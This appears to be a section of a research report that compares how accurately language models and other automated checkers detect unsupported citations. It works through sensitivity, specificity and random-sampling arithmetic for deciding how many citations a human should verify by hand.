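Models were much worse at recognising inaccurate citations than accurate ones. GPT-4 approved nearly all the inaccurate citations, so its F1 was only 0.09 on those, compared with 0.80 on accurate ones. The best system reached an F1 of 0.43 on inaccurate citations. Its search missed almost half of the evidence sentences, but supplying the right sentences raised the score only to 0.52.

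When given the right sentences, that 2024 system gave the correct verdict on 73% of all citations. Mocan and colleagues took their 100 biomedical citations from the same corpus, and GPT-5.6-terra, a much newer model, also scored 73%. The comparison is rough because the two tests counted partial support differently. Still, the lack of progress may be due more to the labels than the models, since people couldn't agree on the labels either.

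Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu presented further results at the 2025 Peer Review Congress in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*. Given the whole cited article, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 55 of 220 erroneous citations (25%). Given only the citing sentence and the five most relevant sentences from the article, it found 113 (51%). The accuracy figures alone don't show this difference. Overall accuracy was 69% both times, so the second procedure must also have misjudged roughly 58 more sound citations than the first.

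The researchers then ran the second procedure on 2,898 other citations, and it flagged 34% of them. That figure is not an error rate, because the procedure also wrongly flags sound citations, about a fifth of them if the test set had the same mix of errors as the full corpus.

### Strict and lenient checkers

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations that the checkers called unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Among three of the checkers, one accepted 60–80% of the citations that another flagged. The two judges of biomedical agents in *OpenBioRQ* disagreed in a similar way.

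Models can be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator accepted. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed on 69% of 80 claims when judging whether each was fully supported. The model was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. Rates of unsupported citation from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same checker and rules.

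Goo and colleagues propose choosing a checker's threshold from examples that people have labelled. Suppose that a team has 99 citations known to be unsupported, and the checker gives each a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. The team ranks the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position k:

k = (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

If the checker flags every citation with that score or lower, it will on average catch at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided they resemble the 99.

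That condition is hard to meet. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold with easy examples, which paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the right paper. At that threshold, the checker caught 90% of the easy examples but only 37% of a harder set, in which the passages were on topic but people had judged that they did not support the claims. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the catch rate, but the checker then wrongly flags more sound citations. Similarly, *sciwrite-lint* caught 98.5% of errors that Samsonau had planted in papers, but it may catch a smaller share of errors that are harder to detect.

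### What a checker would find among 200 citations

A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of unsupported citations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of supported ones that it passes. Suppose that a report has 200 citations, of which 16% (32) are unsupported, and that a checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

unsupported citations flagged = 32 × 0.90 = 28.8

supported citations flagged = 168 × 0.05 = 8.4

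The checker flags about 37 citations, 29 of them correctly, and misses about 3 unsupported ones. A citation that passes has a 98% chance of being supported, up from 84% before the check. If only 2% of the citations were unsupported, the same checker would flag about 13, and fewer than 4 of those would be unsupported.

The 90% and 95% figures are assumptions. The table compares them with two of the checkers that Goo and colleagues tested on 208 human-labeled scientific claims.

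| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged, of 200 | Missed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 90% | 95% | 37 | 3 |
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% | 120 | 3 |

AttrScore-3B leaves a person about as much to read as the assumed checker does, but it misses nearly half of the bad citations. GPT-4o misses few of them but flags more than half of the report. Both models are old. In Mocan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-terra was right on 91% of claims from the same dataset, so newer checkers may come close to the assumed rates when the evidence is in a short abstract, as it is here. No checker described here has reached those rates on errors that authors made themselves.

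Access to sources can matter more than the quality of the checker. If the assumed checker could get full texts for only 57.6% of the citations, as RefVerifier did, it would never examine 85 of the 200. About 14 of those 85 would be unsupported, and the total number of unsupported citations it missed would rise from 3 to 15.

### Spending limited reading time

People still have to read the flagged sources. Annotators who made a similar comparison for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per task, though a task may have covered more than one citation. At ten minutes per citation, checking all 200 would take about 33 hours, and checking the 37 flagged ones would take about six.

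A reader without a checker, or with even less time, should start with the claims that the conclusion depends on. *Understanding before verifying* advises publishers to prioritize citations behind central conclusions, key numbers, method choices and claims with serious consequences. Its checker costs about 1.2 cents per citation, so the advice is mainly for those checking very large numbers of citations, but it makes even more sense for people checking by hand, because their time costs far more. Samsonau's proposed score for papers similarly gives a citation that supplies evidence five times the weight of one that only gives background. Neither source tested whether these priorities catch more of the errors that matter.

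The reader should then check a random sample of the remaining citations. If a share *p* of them is unsupported, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the sample must have at least this many citations:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 16% of citations are unsupported, the reader needs to check 18, which takes about three hours. The number rises to 59 if only 5% are unsupported. Finding no problem in 18 citations is therefore good evidence that fewer than 16% are unsupported, but not that fewer than 5% are. This assumes that the reader recognises every unsupported citation. A reader who recognises only four in five would need to check 22 instead of 18.

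The sample has to be random because errors cluster, and the first 18 references might all come from a carefully written introduction. If a checker has already run, the reader should also sample some citations it passed, since reading the flagged ones cannot show what it missed. With a checker as weak as AttrScore-3B, about 9% of the passed citations would be bad, and a sample of 33 would probably include at least one.

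The formula itself needs no trial. Nobody appears to have tested whether spot checks by editors or readers lead writers to cite more accurately.

Requiring writers to supply the exact passage behind each claim can save readers the time of searching for it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a small test of such a rule, in which every quantitative claim in a set of criteria needed a word-for-word quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed: one contradicted its source, and four went further than the evidence. The writer had read the papers and was under no deadline. With only 15 claims, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 12% to 62%, and the test did not compare the draft with one checked in another way. A quotation can also be exact but cherry-picked, as with GopherCite.

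Whoever runs the checks should report what each check tested. For the report with 200 citations, they might usefully report that all the sources exist, that a person compared the 12 claims behind the conclusion with the full texts, that one of 18 others chosen at random was unsupported, and that nobody compared the remaining 170 with their sources. The model judge in *LegalCiteTrust* grades three such questions separately and agreed well with a legal expert (kappa 0.82), but no study described here tested whether readers judge a report better when they see separate results than when they see only a "verified" mark.
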